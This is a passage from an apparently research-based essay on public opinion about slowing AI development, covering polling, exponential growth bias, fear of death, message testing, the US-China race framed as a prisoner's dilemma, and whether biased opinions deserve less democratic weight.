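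Answers also depend on the period a question covers. Gallup asks about the most important problem "today", so someone who expects AI to become dangerous in 2035 has no reason to name it. Public First asked about the next five years, which favours AI over a passing rise in fuel prices. AI has probably become a higher priority since Seismic's survey, but we can't tell from these polls by how much, because none of them repeated Seismic's question. Gallup repeats its own question every month, and the share naming technology stayed at 1% or less from January to July 2026.

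Rethink Priorities found a similar effect of prompting. In the summer of 2024, it asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and 9% mentioned AI. A year earlier, YouGov had offered people a list of possible causes, and about 17% picked AI, even though they tended to choose fewer causes each. Perhaps the idea doesn't occur to many people until somebody suggests it. Or, as Rethink Priorities also proposes, they think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. People in the second group would only need to hear that others shared their worry to demand a slowdown, without learning anything more about AI.

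Voters can reasonably rank AI below other issues. A woman who cannot pay her rent can want AI slowed down and still vote on housing costs. Even voters who care a lot about AI may not know whom to vote for. In July, 51% of American adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest figure among the 12 subjects that Daniller and colleagues asked about. The next highest was 33%, for the budget deficit.

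People seem more willing to act when AI comes to their neighbourhood. In September 2026, 72% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they opposed an AI data centre in their community, and in October Gallup found that 30% of registered voters considered data-centre construction extremely important to their vote. Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac professor quoted in EconoTimes, thinks AI tests the public's tolerance once it occupies a particular place. But opponents may be worried about electricity bills and water rather than AI's more remote dangers.

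### Sixteen times or five times

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that had been 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to predict its value five years on. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so at the same rate the index would reach about 22,000. About two-thirds of the participants predicted less than a tenth of that. This tendency to underestimate how fast a repeatedly doubling quantity grows is called exponential growth bias.

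Suppose something doubles every seven months. After 28 months it has doubled four times, so it is 2⁴ = 16 times as large. Someone who assumes it grows every seven months by the same amount as in the first seven will expect it to be 1 + 4 = 5 times as large.

| Months | Doubling every seven months | Adding the first gain each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 14 | 4 | 3 |
| 21 | 8 | 4 |
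| 28 | 16 | 5 |
| 42 | 64 | 7 |

Both methods give the same answer for the first seven months and similar answers for the next seven, so a person who uses the second method gets little warning before being badly wrong.

The example resembles a real trend. In March 2025 METR, the evaluator that later investigated the Hugging Face break-in, estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. It measured length by how long a task takes a skilled person. If agents can manage one-hour tasks today, the trend implies they will manage 16-hour tasks, about two working days, in 28 months. Our imagined forecaster expects five-hour tasks by then.

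In late March 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues tested whether correcting the bias changes people's views on COVID-19 policy. They found that many Americans thought cases were rising by a similar number each day. People instructed to avoid this error expected the virus to spread faster and were more supportive of social distancing. This is the best evidence that the bias can weaken support for a burdensome precaution. The finding does not necessarily apply to AI, since the virus was already killing people and the measures were already familiar.

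In the same year, Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele tested several ways of describing an epidemic. Most participants drastically underestimated how many infections a set of measures would prevent. They did better when told the doubling time instead of the daily growth rate. The typical participant answered correctly when asked how much time the measures would gain rather than how many cases they would avoid.

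A pause in AI development raises the same difficulty. If a seven-month pause delays everything by exactly seven months, the quantity that doubles every seven months will have doubled three times instead of four after 28 months, reaching 8 instead of 16. Someone who adds the first gain each time expects it to reach 4 instead of 5, and so thinks the pause makes a difference of 1 rather than 8.

People who underestimate how fast AI will improve also underestimate how much a pause would hold back, whether they fear what AI will be able to do or hope for new medicines. The bias makes a slowdown look less important, for good or ill, but doesn't necessarily make people oppose it. This could explain why people with views on AI don't put it high on their list of problems. The bias could even raise support later, because people who underestimate growth are repeatedly surprised by it, as a slight majority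 in Quinnipiac's March poll seem to have been.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the bias makes warnings such as *AI 2027* easy to dismiss. That 2025 scenario, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI systems that rapidly build better versions of themselves. It may feel like fiction to a reader who expects steady progress. But a reader who has thought about exponential growth can also doubt the scenario, because she expects the growth to end, as a virus stops spreading when it runs out of people to infect. The numbers in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiment followed a known rule, whereas nobody knows how long the trend in AI will last, or whether an agent that can do tasks 16 times as long is twice, 16 times or a thousand times as dangerous.

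### When people expect powerful AI

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of 1,026 Swedes, conducted between June and October 2024. Participants said whether they thought AI would lead to each of six developments, and those who said yes to one then estimated when it would happen.

| AI will lead to … | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% |
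| a major increase in unemployment | 40.9% |
| a major improvement in living standards | 40.3% |
| a major deterioration of democracy | 38.7% |
| superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% |
| machines that can do all types of jobs as well as humans | 28.4% |

They expected the medical breakthroughs within six to ten years, but put machines that match humans at every job more than 20 years away. For someone with these expectations, a pause delays medicines that are coming soon to avoid a danger that their children may face. The same person might want a pause if they expected both in 2030.

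Fewer than three in ten of the Swedes, though, thought AI would ever do all jobs as well as people. Exponential growth bias can explain why someone expects this in 2060 rather than 2035, but it is a poor explanation for "never". People who expect it never to happen may think that some work, such as comforting a dying patient, needs a human being however capable machines become. More respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines to match humans at everything, so at least 5% must have expected the first without the second. These beliefs are compatible, because a machine could escape human control without being able to care for patients as well as a person can.

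Fors Connolly and colleagues also sorted respondents into groups with similar answers. About 47% were optimists, who mostly expected benefits, and 11% were sceptics, who expected little benefit or harm. The remaining 42% were ambivalent and expected both. Of these, 81% foresaw medical breakthroughs and 65% foresaw superintelligence getting out of control. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly were more often optimists than sceptics. But after adjusting for education, age and gender, they were about as likely to be ambivalent as optimistic, so feeling well informed did not seem to stop people worrying. Only a quarter of those invited took part, and much has happened in AI since, so the percentages are a rough guide to what Swedes think now.

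Americans expect much less of AI in the near future than the people who build it do. In surveys that Anthropic published in October 2026 as *The AI expectations gap*, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. We would expect this pattern if the public judged AI's current abilities correctly but underestimated their growth.

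It would also arise if the staff overestimated growth. People who expect AI to transform science are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, where they gain financially if it does. Staff who answered the survey may also be more enthusiastic than those who ignored it. On the other hand, the staff see new models before anyone else. It will be clear in 2030 which group was better calibrated, but a government deciding on a pause in 2026 can't wait until then.

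In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a panel about a much broader milestone, AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predictions) said 2047. Both dates are more than 20 years away, like the Swedes' answer to a still more demanding question. If the panel is right, people who think such AI is decades away are not underestimating the pace of progress. Whether the public seems biased about timelines therefore depends on which experts it is compared with.

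Shorter timelines may not change people's minds about policy either. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told Americans that experts expected transformative AI by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060. The date made little difference to support for policies to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, such as retraining, though some participants probably did not believe the earliest date. The policies did not include a slowdown, which depends more on timing because a government can retrain workers after they lose their jobs but has to slow development before the system exists. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people would demand a pause as soon as they accepted a shorter forecast.

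### Avoiding thoughts of death

Warning people that AI could kill everyone also reminds them that they could die. In 1986 Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed what became terror management theory, the idea that people need some protection to live calmly with the knowledge that they will die. They find it in self-esteem and in a shared worldview, such as a religion or national identity, that gives their lives meaning and will outlast them. The theory predicts that a reminder of death makes people defend that worldview more strongly and judge those who violate it more harshly.

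In an early test, 22 municipal judges in Arizona set bail for a woman accused of prostitution in an invented case. Judges who had first written about their own death set it at $455 on average, compared with $50 for the others. A 2010 meta-analysis by Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 experiments and found a fairly large average effect.

A group of laboratories then tried to repeat a classic 1994 study, in which Americans who had written about their own death more strongly preferred the writer of an essay praising the United States to the writer of one criticising it. Richard Klein and colleagues reported in 2022 that the 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants after exclusions, had found no such effect. Some of the laboratories had followed advice from the original researchers, but this made no difference. Armand Chatard and colleagues replied that the effect appeared among the advised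 laboratories if one left out those with too few participants, as the original plan had required. Even so, an effect that depends on such a choice is unlikely to be as large as the early studies suggested, and journals may have published successful experiments more readily than failures.

Trippenbach and colleagues use this theory to explain why warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public. They argue that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will trigger people's defences, so that they notice it and then dismiss it. The failed replication removes much of the reason to expect a powerful defence whenever death comes up. It does not refute their argument directly, because it measured loyalty to the United States rather than reactions to a warning. People do dislike some conversations about death, and some put off writing a will.

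Public concern about other extinction threats is harder to reconcile with the claim that fear of death stops people from thinking about AI. In the British survey by Rethink Priorities, 58% of people named climate change as a likely cause of human extinction, 42% named nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% named pandemics. If fear of death had this effect, it should also have stopped people from thinking about nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that people can picture nuclear war because of Hiroshima and the other cities bombed in the Second World War. This may well be true, but then familiarity, not fear of death, explains the difference.

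The theory also gives no clear prediction about AI policy. If reminders of death make people cling to what they already value, a devout man might become more hostile to machines that imitate the human mind, while an entrepreneur who takes pride in American technology might become more determined to build them.

### How bad extinction seems

Even people who can think calmly about extinction may not give it special weight. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only killing everyone prevents all future generations from existing.

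*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, reports several studies with a total of 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States. Most people thought humanity should try to prevent its extinction. But when they compared no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone, only about 23% thought the difference between the last two was greater than the difference between the first two.

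The researchers then changed the story to find out why. About 44% of participants thought the loss of the last 20% mattered more when the victims were zebras, and about 47% did when the catastrophe made people infertile without killing anyone. The figure rose to about 77% when participants read that humanity would otherwise go on to have an extremely good future. People seem to focus on the suffering and death of those alive at the time, and to think about what is lost afterwards only when the suffering is less vivid or the future is explicitly described.

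Their first answers may be right. Philosophers disagree about whether we owe anything to people who will never exist, and someone who thinks we don't can consistently regard extinction as little worse than the death of 80% of people. The participants who changed their answer after a description of a good future may have corrected an oversight, or they may have accepted a premise they would normally doubt.

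For most decisions about slowing AI, this way of judging makes little difference. If we count only people now alive, a one-year delay that causes a million deaths is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than one in 8,000. If the catastrophe would kill 80% of them instead, the threshold is one in 6,400. Someone who ignores future generations therefore has almost as strong a reason to delay in the second case as in the first.

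Overlooking future generations may matter more for how people respond to campaigns. If people think of extinction as a very large number of deaths, a speaker who stresses that humanity would end forever is raising a consideration that many listeners don't weigh. This could also partly explain why participants in Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments thought an AI catastrophe would have about the same impact as present harms, though it can't fully explain why people would equate misinformation with the death of everyone.

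### Which warnings move people to act

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times. A message scored above zero if people picked it as most likely more often than as least likely.

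Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons had a modest effect, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract's claim that it was the worst "across all demographics" is too strong. Messages about children were the most consistent. All three scored well, and they appealed to people without children too. Messages about weapons did best among Trump voters and the oldest participants.

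The method forces people to choose between messages, which prevents them from calling every one compelling, but it measures only relative preference. One of the six themes has to come last, even if all six are persuasive. If 60% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 50% after reading about extinction, the test could produce the same ranking as it would if the figures were 6% and 5%. Yet a campaign about extinction would work well in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

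Three messages are also a small sample of the possible arguments on a theme. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message, written in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was about zero. Three different messages about existential risk might have done better or worse. Still, these particular warnings of extinction moved Americans less than these warnings about jobs and children, and the pattern across groups makes it unlikely that the difference was due to chance.

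Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to avoidance of death, exponential growth bias and the self-reference effect, but the test measured none of these. They acknowledge that they inferred these causes from research in other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. Because they aim to mobilise the public, they have good reason to find out which messages work, but no particular reason to check which explanation is correct.

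Some of their findings count against the first explanation. Weapons of mass destruction did better than existential risk, though both involve death on a huge scale. In the focus groups, participants who talked about children repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. When Raine's story reached the news in August 2025, Google searches for "AI suicide" rose steeply, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. The statement on extinction risk that many leading AI researchers signed in May 2023 had produced only a small peak in searches for "AI extinction". The researchers admit that search data are a crude measure of concern, but the data give little reason to think that people turn away from every story that involves death.

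The self-reference effect fits these findings better, though it is narrower than this use of it. In a 1977 memory study, Timothy Rogers and colleagues asked people questions about a list of adjectives, and found that they remembered a word better if they had considered whether it described them than if they had considered its meaning or sound. People may plausibly also act more readily on dangers that could affect them or their families, but a simpler explanation is that they think job losses are likely and extinction is not. Acting first on the danger they think is more likely would be a bias only if they had misjudged the odds.

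Even the best theme may not produce political pressure. People in the focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Those who do act over jobs or children might ask for something other than a slowdown. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that outrage over particular harms will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would apply to catastrophic risks as well. They concede that the outrage could lead only to age limits for chatbots. A parent who signed a petition because of Adam Raine could be satisfied with such a law, and companies could keep training more powerful models as fast as before.

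## Rivalry with China and the fear of falling behind

In deciding how fast to develop AI, the United States must consider what China will do as well as the technology's dangers and benefits, because it could lose its lead by slowing down. President Trump opposes a slowdown for this reason, and politicians in both parties speak of AI as a race. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes them both and argues that fear of falling behind has become a powerful argument against regulating AI in Washington and, in a somewhat different form, in Beijing. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

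Some of this fear may come from known biases, but there is also an argument for racing that doesn't depend on any bias.

### Slowing alone and slowing together

Suppose the United States and China can each slow down or race. A catastrophe would cost each of them 100 points, wherever it started. Being ahead is worth 20 points and being behind costs 20. The chance of a catastrophe is 30% if both race, 25% if only one slows down and 10% if both do. If the United States slows down alone, it can expect

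−(0.25 × 100) − 20 = −45.

The other results follow in the same way.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows down** | US −10, China −10 | US −45, China −5 |
| **US races** | US −5, China −45 | US −30, China −30 |

If China races, the United States does better by racing too, because slowing down alone would give up the lead and leave most of the danger in place. If China slows down, the United States still does slightly better by racing. China faces the same choice, so both race and end up with a payoff of −30, although both would get −10 if they both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An American who opposes a pause for this reason may fear a catastrophe as much as someone who supports a pause.

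An agreement changes the best choice if each side can tell whether the other is keeping it. Suppose both would go back to racing as soon as inspectors caught either of them cheating. If they catch a cheat with probability *p*, cheating brings

−30*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = −5 − 25*p*.

This is worse than −10 when *p* is above 0.2, so inspectors who caught one cheat in four would be enough. If being ahead were worth 60 points instead of 20, they would have to catch about 70% of cheats. They would also have to catch them quickly, since a country caught after two years might already have won.

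*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) describes proposals for an inspectorate, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would keep a register of approved operators and visit the sites where companies train models. Nobody knows how often the inspectorate would detect secret training. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests separating the management of shared risks from the competition over capabilities. That could work for an agreement to report accidents, but a slowdown is harder to separate from the competition because it limits capabilities.

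The case for racing depends on the payoffs. If being behind meant losing only 4 points, the United States would do better to slow down even while China raced (−29 against −30). The loss from a 90-day wait might be this small for a country that was a year ahead, because it would still be ahead afterwards. And if being ahead were worth only 10 points, each country would want to slow down as long as the other did. A mistaken belief that the other was racing could then be enough to start a race. This possibility deserves attention because Transformer reports evidence that Americans have misunderstood China's priorities in AI.

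The Chinese public doesn't seem to be demanding an unregulated AI race. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed seven countries and found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. But ordinary people in China have little influence over their government's policy.

### Zero-sum thinking and group loyalty

Zero-sum thinking means treating one side's gain as the other's loss even when both could gain or both could lose. Daniel Meegan tested it in 2010 at a university that marked students against a fixed standard, so any number of them could do well. He showed students the marks already given for presentations in a course and asked them to predict the next one. After many high marks, they were more likely to predict a low one, as if high marks were running out. They did not make the opposite mistake after many low marks, so a general belief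 that luck evens out can't easily explain the result.

Someone who thought about AI this way would see only the 20 points for being ahead or behind. It would look equally good to her if both countries raced or both slowed down, since neither changes who is ahead, so she would see no point in an agreement. Yet both countries would suffer if AI escaped human control, and a malaria vaccine designed by AI in Shanghai would also protect Americans. Zero-sum thinking is accurate for other things. Only one country can be the leader, and one country's advantage in cyberweapons is a disadvantage for the other.

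Group loyalty can make people value being ahead for its own sake. In 1971 Henri Tajfel and colleagues divided schoolboys in Bristol into two groups, supposedly based on whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy then awarded points worth money to anonymous members of both groups, but never to himself. In one set of choices, he could give 19 points to a boy in his own group and 25 to a boy in the other, or 7 to his own and 1 to the other, or something in between. The boys tended to sacrifice some of their own group's points to stay ahead of the other group.

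Later researchers have repeated this kind of experiment many times. In 2014 Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined 212 results on cooperation and found that people cooperate more with members of their own group (*d* = 0.32). Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim found something closer to Tajfel's result in a 2017 survey experiment on trade. Some Americans who saw trade as a competition between countries preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its trading partner over one that helped both.

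None of these experiments was about AI. If the results also apply to AI, both biases would make an agreement with China less attractive and reduce support for slowing down at home. Group loyalty could also make people want only China to slow its AI development.

The closest evidence on AI comes from *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), which reports a survey of 2,000 adults that spring by RAND, a research organisation. People who were more familiar with AI thought American leadership in it was more important, but they were not much more worried about China leading. RAND concluded that this worry reflects rivalry with China in general rather than fears about AI. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since a person who knows little about AI can still have good reason not to want a hostile government to lead in any powerful technology.

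### Why people want both leadership and caution

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, at least when leading requires no sacrifice. In RAND's survey, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% gave it a 10. RAND called this "a resounding yes" to the idea that the country must win. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults in June, found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Pew's respondents look much less fervent, but someone who picks 6 out of 10 might well choose "somewhat important" when offered words instead of numbers.

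Many people who value American leadership in AI also want the technology overseen. Sargent and colleagues report that 78% of respondents to the RAND survey rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable systems at 6 or more. Since 72% rated American leadership that highly, at least 50% (72 + 78 − 100) must have done so for both.

People can consistently say that AI safety and staying ahead of China are both very important, because calling two things important doesn't rank them. Someone can likewise think that low taxes and good hospitals are both very important and not rank them until she has to choose. Some people may also see their country's leadership as a way to get safety, because they trust it to be more careful than China.

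When people rate several priorities on the same scale, they rate competing with China well below safety. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, as Ortutay and Sanders report. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey with similar results, but that survey was commissioned by a campaign of artists whose work AI threatens.

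In Pew's survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over considered American leadership in AI very or extremely important, compared with 26% of those under 30. Older voters were also the most concerned about AI in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, so wanting to lead in a technology and worrying about it can evidently go together.

Many Americans think their country has already fallen behind in AI. When Pew asked which country was more advanced, 36% said China, 18% said neither, 33% were not sure, and only 12% shared President Trump's view that the United States is ahead. A person who thinks China is ahead might conclude that the United States has no lead to lose by slowing down, or that it must move faster to catch up. Pew did not ask about slowing down, so we can't tell which reaction is more common.

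### When pollsters make people choose

Several pollsters have asked people to weigh AI safety directly against competition. Fox News did so in the poll of 1,001 registered voters that Balara describes. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) reports two surveys by the polling firm Change Research, one of 2,299 voters in March 2025 and one of 2,702 in April 2026. In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,040 Americans two such questions, according to TIME.

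| Poll | The cautious choice | What it was set against | Chose caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach, to manage potential risks | Rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules for AI | Potentially giving up the lead to China | A majority |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Stricter rules for AI at home | Making American companies less competitive globally | A majority |
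| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | A "careful controlled approach" that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | Moving as fast as possible, to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Using America's lead to stop any country from building powerful AI | Building it as fast as possible, to outpace China | 50% (23% chose speed) |

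The cautious option was the most popular in every poll, and among Republicans in most of them. Change Research's wording is the toughest test because it mentioned a drawback of the cautious choice. Fox News asked about careful development without saying that it might let China get ahead, and few people will say they oppose being careful.

The 2024 questions also favoured caution by presenting it as part of the competition. One described care as a way to deny weapons to America's enemies. The other offered the option of keeping the lead and using it to restrain everyone else, which would appeal both to people who want safety and to people who want to stop China. Still, only half chose it. The March 2025 survey shows how much the two aims overlap, since a majority of voters also supported keeping America's lead and slowing AI development in China.

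None of the polls in the table tests the argument for racing in the payoff table. The polls asked whether safety was worth losing the lead, which assumes that rules at home would make respondents safer. People who oppose slowing down unilaterally reject that assumption. In the example, slowing down unilaterally lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 30% to 25%. A voter who told Change Research that she would accept losing the lead for stricter rules could reasonably change her mind if she learned that China would carry on and most of the danger would remain. She could also become more willing to slow down if she learned that China would slow down too.

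Many Americans are open to an international arrangement. RAND asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above", but more than half of those who chose an organisation picked a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. People who were more worried about Chinese leadership were more likely to choose the US government or private American companies. This is a problem for supporters of an agreement, because the people most afraid of China may be the least willing to trust the inspectors who could make racing unnecessary.

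### Does talk of a race change people's minds?

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the most direct experiment on messages about an AI race in June 2018. They surveyed 2,000 American adults and registered their analysis in advance, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Executive summary* of their 2019 report. Everyone first read that an AI arms race was beginning and that both countries were spending billions of dollars on AI for weapons, surveillance and propaganda. About a quarter read nothing else. The others read one of three messages:

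- *Nationalism:* the United States should invest much more to stay ahead, since China has a "21st Century Manhattan Project".
- *War risks:* a race could lead to catastrophic accidents, and Elon Musk thinks it the likeliest cause of a third world war.
- *Common humanity:* a race could lead to catastrophic accidents, but Stephen Hawking believed that researchers could create AI for the good of the world.

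Participants then said whether they agreed that the country should invest more in military AI, even at the risk of worsening the arms race. They also said whether they agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. The percentages come from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Topline questionnaire*.

| Message | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
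|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% |
| Nationalism | 48% | 46% |
| War risks | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 51% |

With about 500 people in each group, any of these differences could easily be due to chance. The nationalist message did not raise support for military AI. When the researchers took account of how strongly people agreed, they did find one effect, that Musk's warning reduced support for military investment. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on the experiment, reports a 27% reduction. That appears to be a percentage of an average only a little above neutral, which makes the change sound large. Excluding people who answered "don't know", the average fell from about 0.62 to 0.43 on a scale from −2 to 2, an effect size of roughly 0.16.

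Most participants also did not see arming and cooperating as alternatives. Their answers to the statement about arming were almost unrelated to their answers to the one about cooperating (a correlation of −0.05). Similarly, people in later polls wanted both leadership and safety.

The experiment can't show what happens when people hear about a race for the first time, because even the group that received no message had just read that one was beginning. It also measured views on military spending rather than the pace of AI development, and it took place more than four years before most Americans had heard of ChatGPT.

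Some research on autonomous weapons suggests that having a rival can change public opinion. A survey by Charli Carpenter had found widespread opposition to these weapons. The political scientist Michael Horowitz built on her survey and found that support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary, as he explained on the blog Duck of Minerva (2016). In a later lecture, reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he said that people's moral qualms went away when they heard that America's adversaries were already deploying such weapons. The effect may be weaker for chatbots, because a rival's chatbot is a much weaker reason to want one of your own than a rival's weapon is.

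In a more recent experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues found that it made no significant difference to support for autonomous weapons whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. Both scenarios included an enemy, so the comparison doesn't show whether having a rival affects support. In a 2025 pilot study with 199 Americans, reported in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu found less support for using an advanced technology if a competing country owned it. Support averaged 2.6, compared with 3.5 for an American technology. This difference may not reflect views on the pace of development, since someone could avoid a Chinese app for fear of spying and have no view on how fast American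 companies should work.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test since 2018 of whether talk of a race with China makes Americans less willing to slow AI down. It still could, because the 2018 messages were short, and years of hearing the same thing from presidents and company leaders might change opinions even though one paragraph did not. But in polls, caution remains popular even when the question mentions China.

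A good test would separate rivalry from the argument in the payoff table. Researchers could ask three randomly assigned groups about the same two-year pause, telling the first nothing about China, the second that China will carry on, and the third that China will pause too, with inspectors in both countries. If support were lower only in the second group, people would be responding to what a pause could achieve. If it were also lower in the third, where China gains no advantage, the more likely reason would be distrust of the inspectors or dislike of any deal with a rival. A follow-up question about the inspectors could help distinguish them.

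## What the biases mean for democratic decisions about the pace of AI

Politicians on either side of the debate over a pause could treat a bias behind an opinion as a reason to give that opinion less weight. An opponent of a pause could cite research on dread and say that people want AI slowed down only because they are frightened. A supporter could dismiss those who oppose a pause as zero-sum thinkers obsessed with China.

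### From finding a bias to discounting an opinion

Applied to supporters of a pause, the argument has four steps:

1. Many supporters of a pause have a certain bias.
2. They support the pause because of it.
3. An opinion that people hold because of a bias deserves less weight in public decisions.
4. So the government should give less weight to support for a pause.

Experiments can show that a bias exists, but judging its effect on a democratic decision also requires an estimate of how much support would remain without it. Suppose 64% of voters support a pause, and a bias raises support by 0.22 standard deviations, the average effect of opportunity cost neglect. If opinions follow a bell curve, about 56% would support the pause without the bias. If the bias instead raised support by 0.45 standard deviations, the average effect of omission bias, about 46% would support the pause without it,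 which is less than a majority.

But omission bias might instead lower support for a pause, in which case removing it would raise support from 64% to about 79%. A politician who wanted to correct the polls for this bias wouldn't know whether to adjust the level of support up or down.

The argument also applies to opponents of a pause. Suppose 60 of 100 voters support a pause, 20 of them only because of a bias, and 40 oppose it, 8 of them only because of a bias. If we leave out everyone whose view depends on a bias, 40 supporters and 32 opponents remain, so the pause still wins. Someone who looked for bias only among the supporters would have counted 40 on each side.

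Even a well-founded diagnosis of bias doesn't settle whether the reasons people give are correct. A woman might want a pause because she thinks no company could switch off an AI system that had copied itself to computers abroad. If a psychologist finds that she scores high on dread, we still don't know whether she is right.

Whether the third step holds depends on how the opinion is used. Bias matters a great deal if a campaigner cites a poll as evidence that AI is dangerous, because a million people who share an error are no more reliable than one. It matters less if the poll is cited as evidence that the public does not consent to the risk. A patient who refuses an operation because of an exaggerated fear has still refused it, and her doctor can explain the risks and ask again but may not operate without her consent.

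### Sunstein against Kahan and colleagues

Governments, unlike doctors, often overrule the people they serve. Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, rejects the precautionary principle as incoherent and wants regulators to weigh costs and benefits carefully instead. He would give much of this work to experts who are partly shielded from public alarm. He thinks elected governments should respond to people's values but not to their factual mistakes.

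He proposes a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" as an exception for the most serious dangers, so his approach wouldn't necessarily rule out a pause. Under this principle, an official who found an AI catastrophe plausible but could not estimate its probability might order a pause if it did not cost too much or create comparable dangers.

Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic, Donald Braman and John Gastil replied to Sunstein in a 2006 review, "Fear of Democracy". They argue that people's beliefs about risk express their ideas of a good society. Someone who prizes free markets tends to doubt that industry harms the environment, because admitting it would justify regulation, while someone who resents the power of industry tends to believe it. If they are right, experts who correct the public's supposed errors may be overruling its values. A person who calls AI dangerous may partly mean that a few companies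 should not have so much power.

Sunstein rightly answered that a belief can be false whatever values lead people to it. A man who keeps a gun because he admires self-reliance is wrong to believe that it makes his family safer if it makes them less safe. But no expert can calculate whether a thousand deaths in an AI attack are worse than a thousand deaths from a disease that AI might have cured. Counting them equally in a cost-benefit analysis is a choice about values, and Kahan and colleagues reasonably argue that voters should have a part in it.

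In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 Americans for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and found almost no difference between the political parties in beliefs about AI's risks. About 49% of Democrats, 50% of independents and 47% of Republicans considered AI highly risky for society. This suggests that worldviews did not shape beliefs about AI as strongly as they shape beliefs about guns. By September 2026, however, Democrats were 22 percentage points more likely than Republicans to tell AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

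More information might widen such a gap. In a 2009 experiment on nanotechnology, Kahan and other colleagues found that people with different worldviews had similar opinions of the technology when they knew little about it, but their opinions diverged after they read balanced information.

The public seems to want both science and values to count. When Eom and colleagues asked how much of the debate about AI policy should focus on each, respondents on average gave 57% to science and 42% to the public's values. Xiyue (2026) similarly argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies of ordinary citizens are suited to questions of values and acceptable risk, but not to diagnosing technical incidents. For a pause, researchers could estimate how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, and citizens could decide how many delayed cures would be acceptable in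 return.

### How experts and the public see AI

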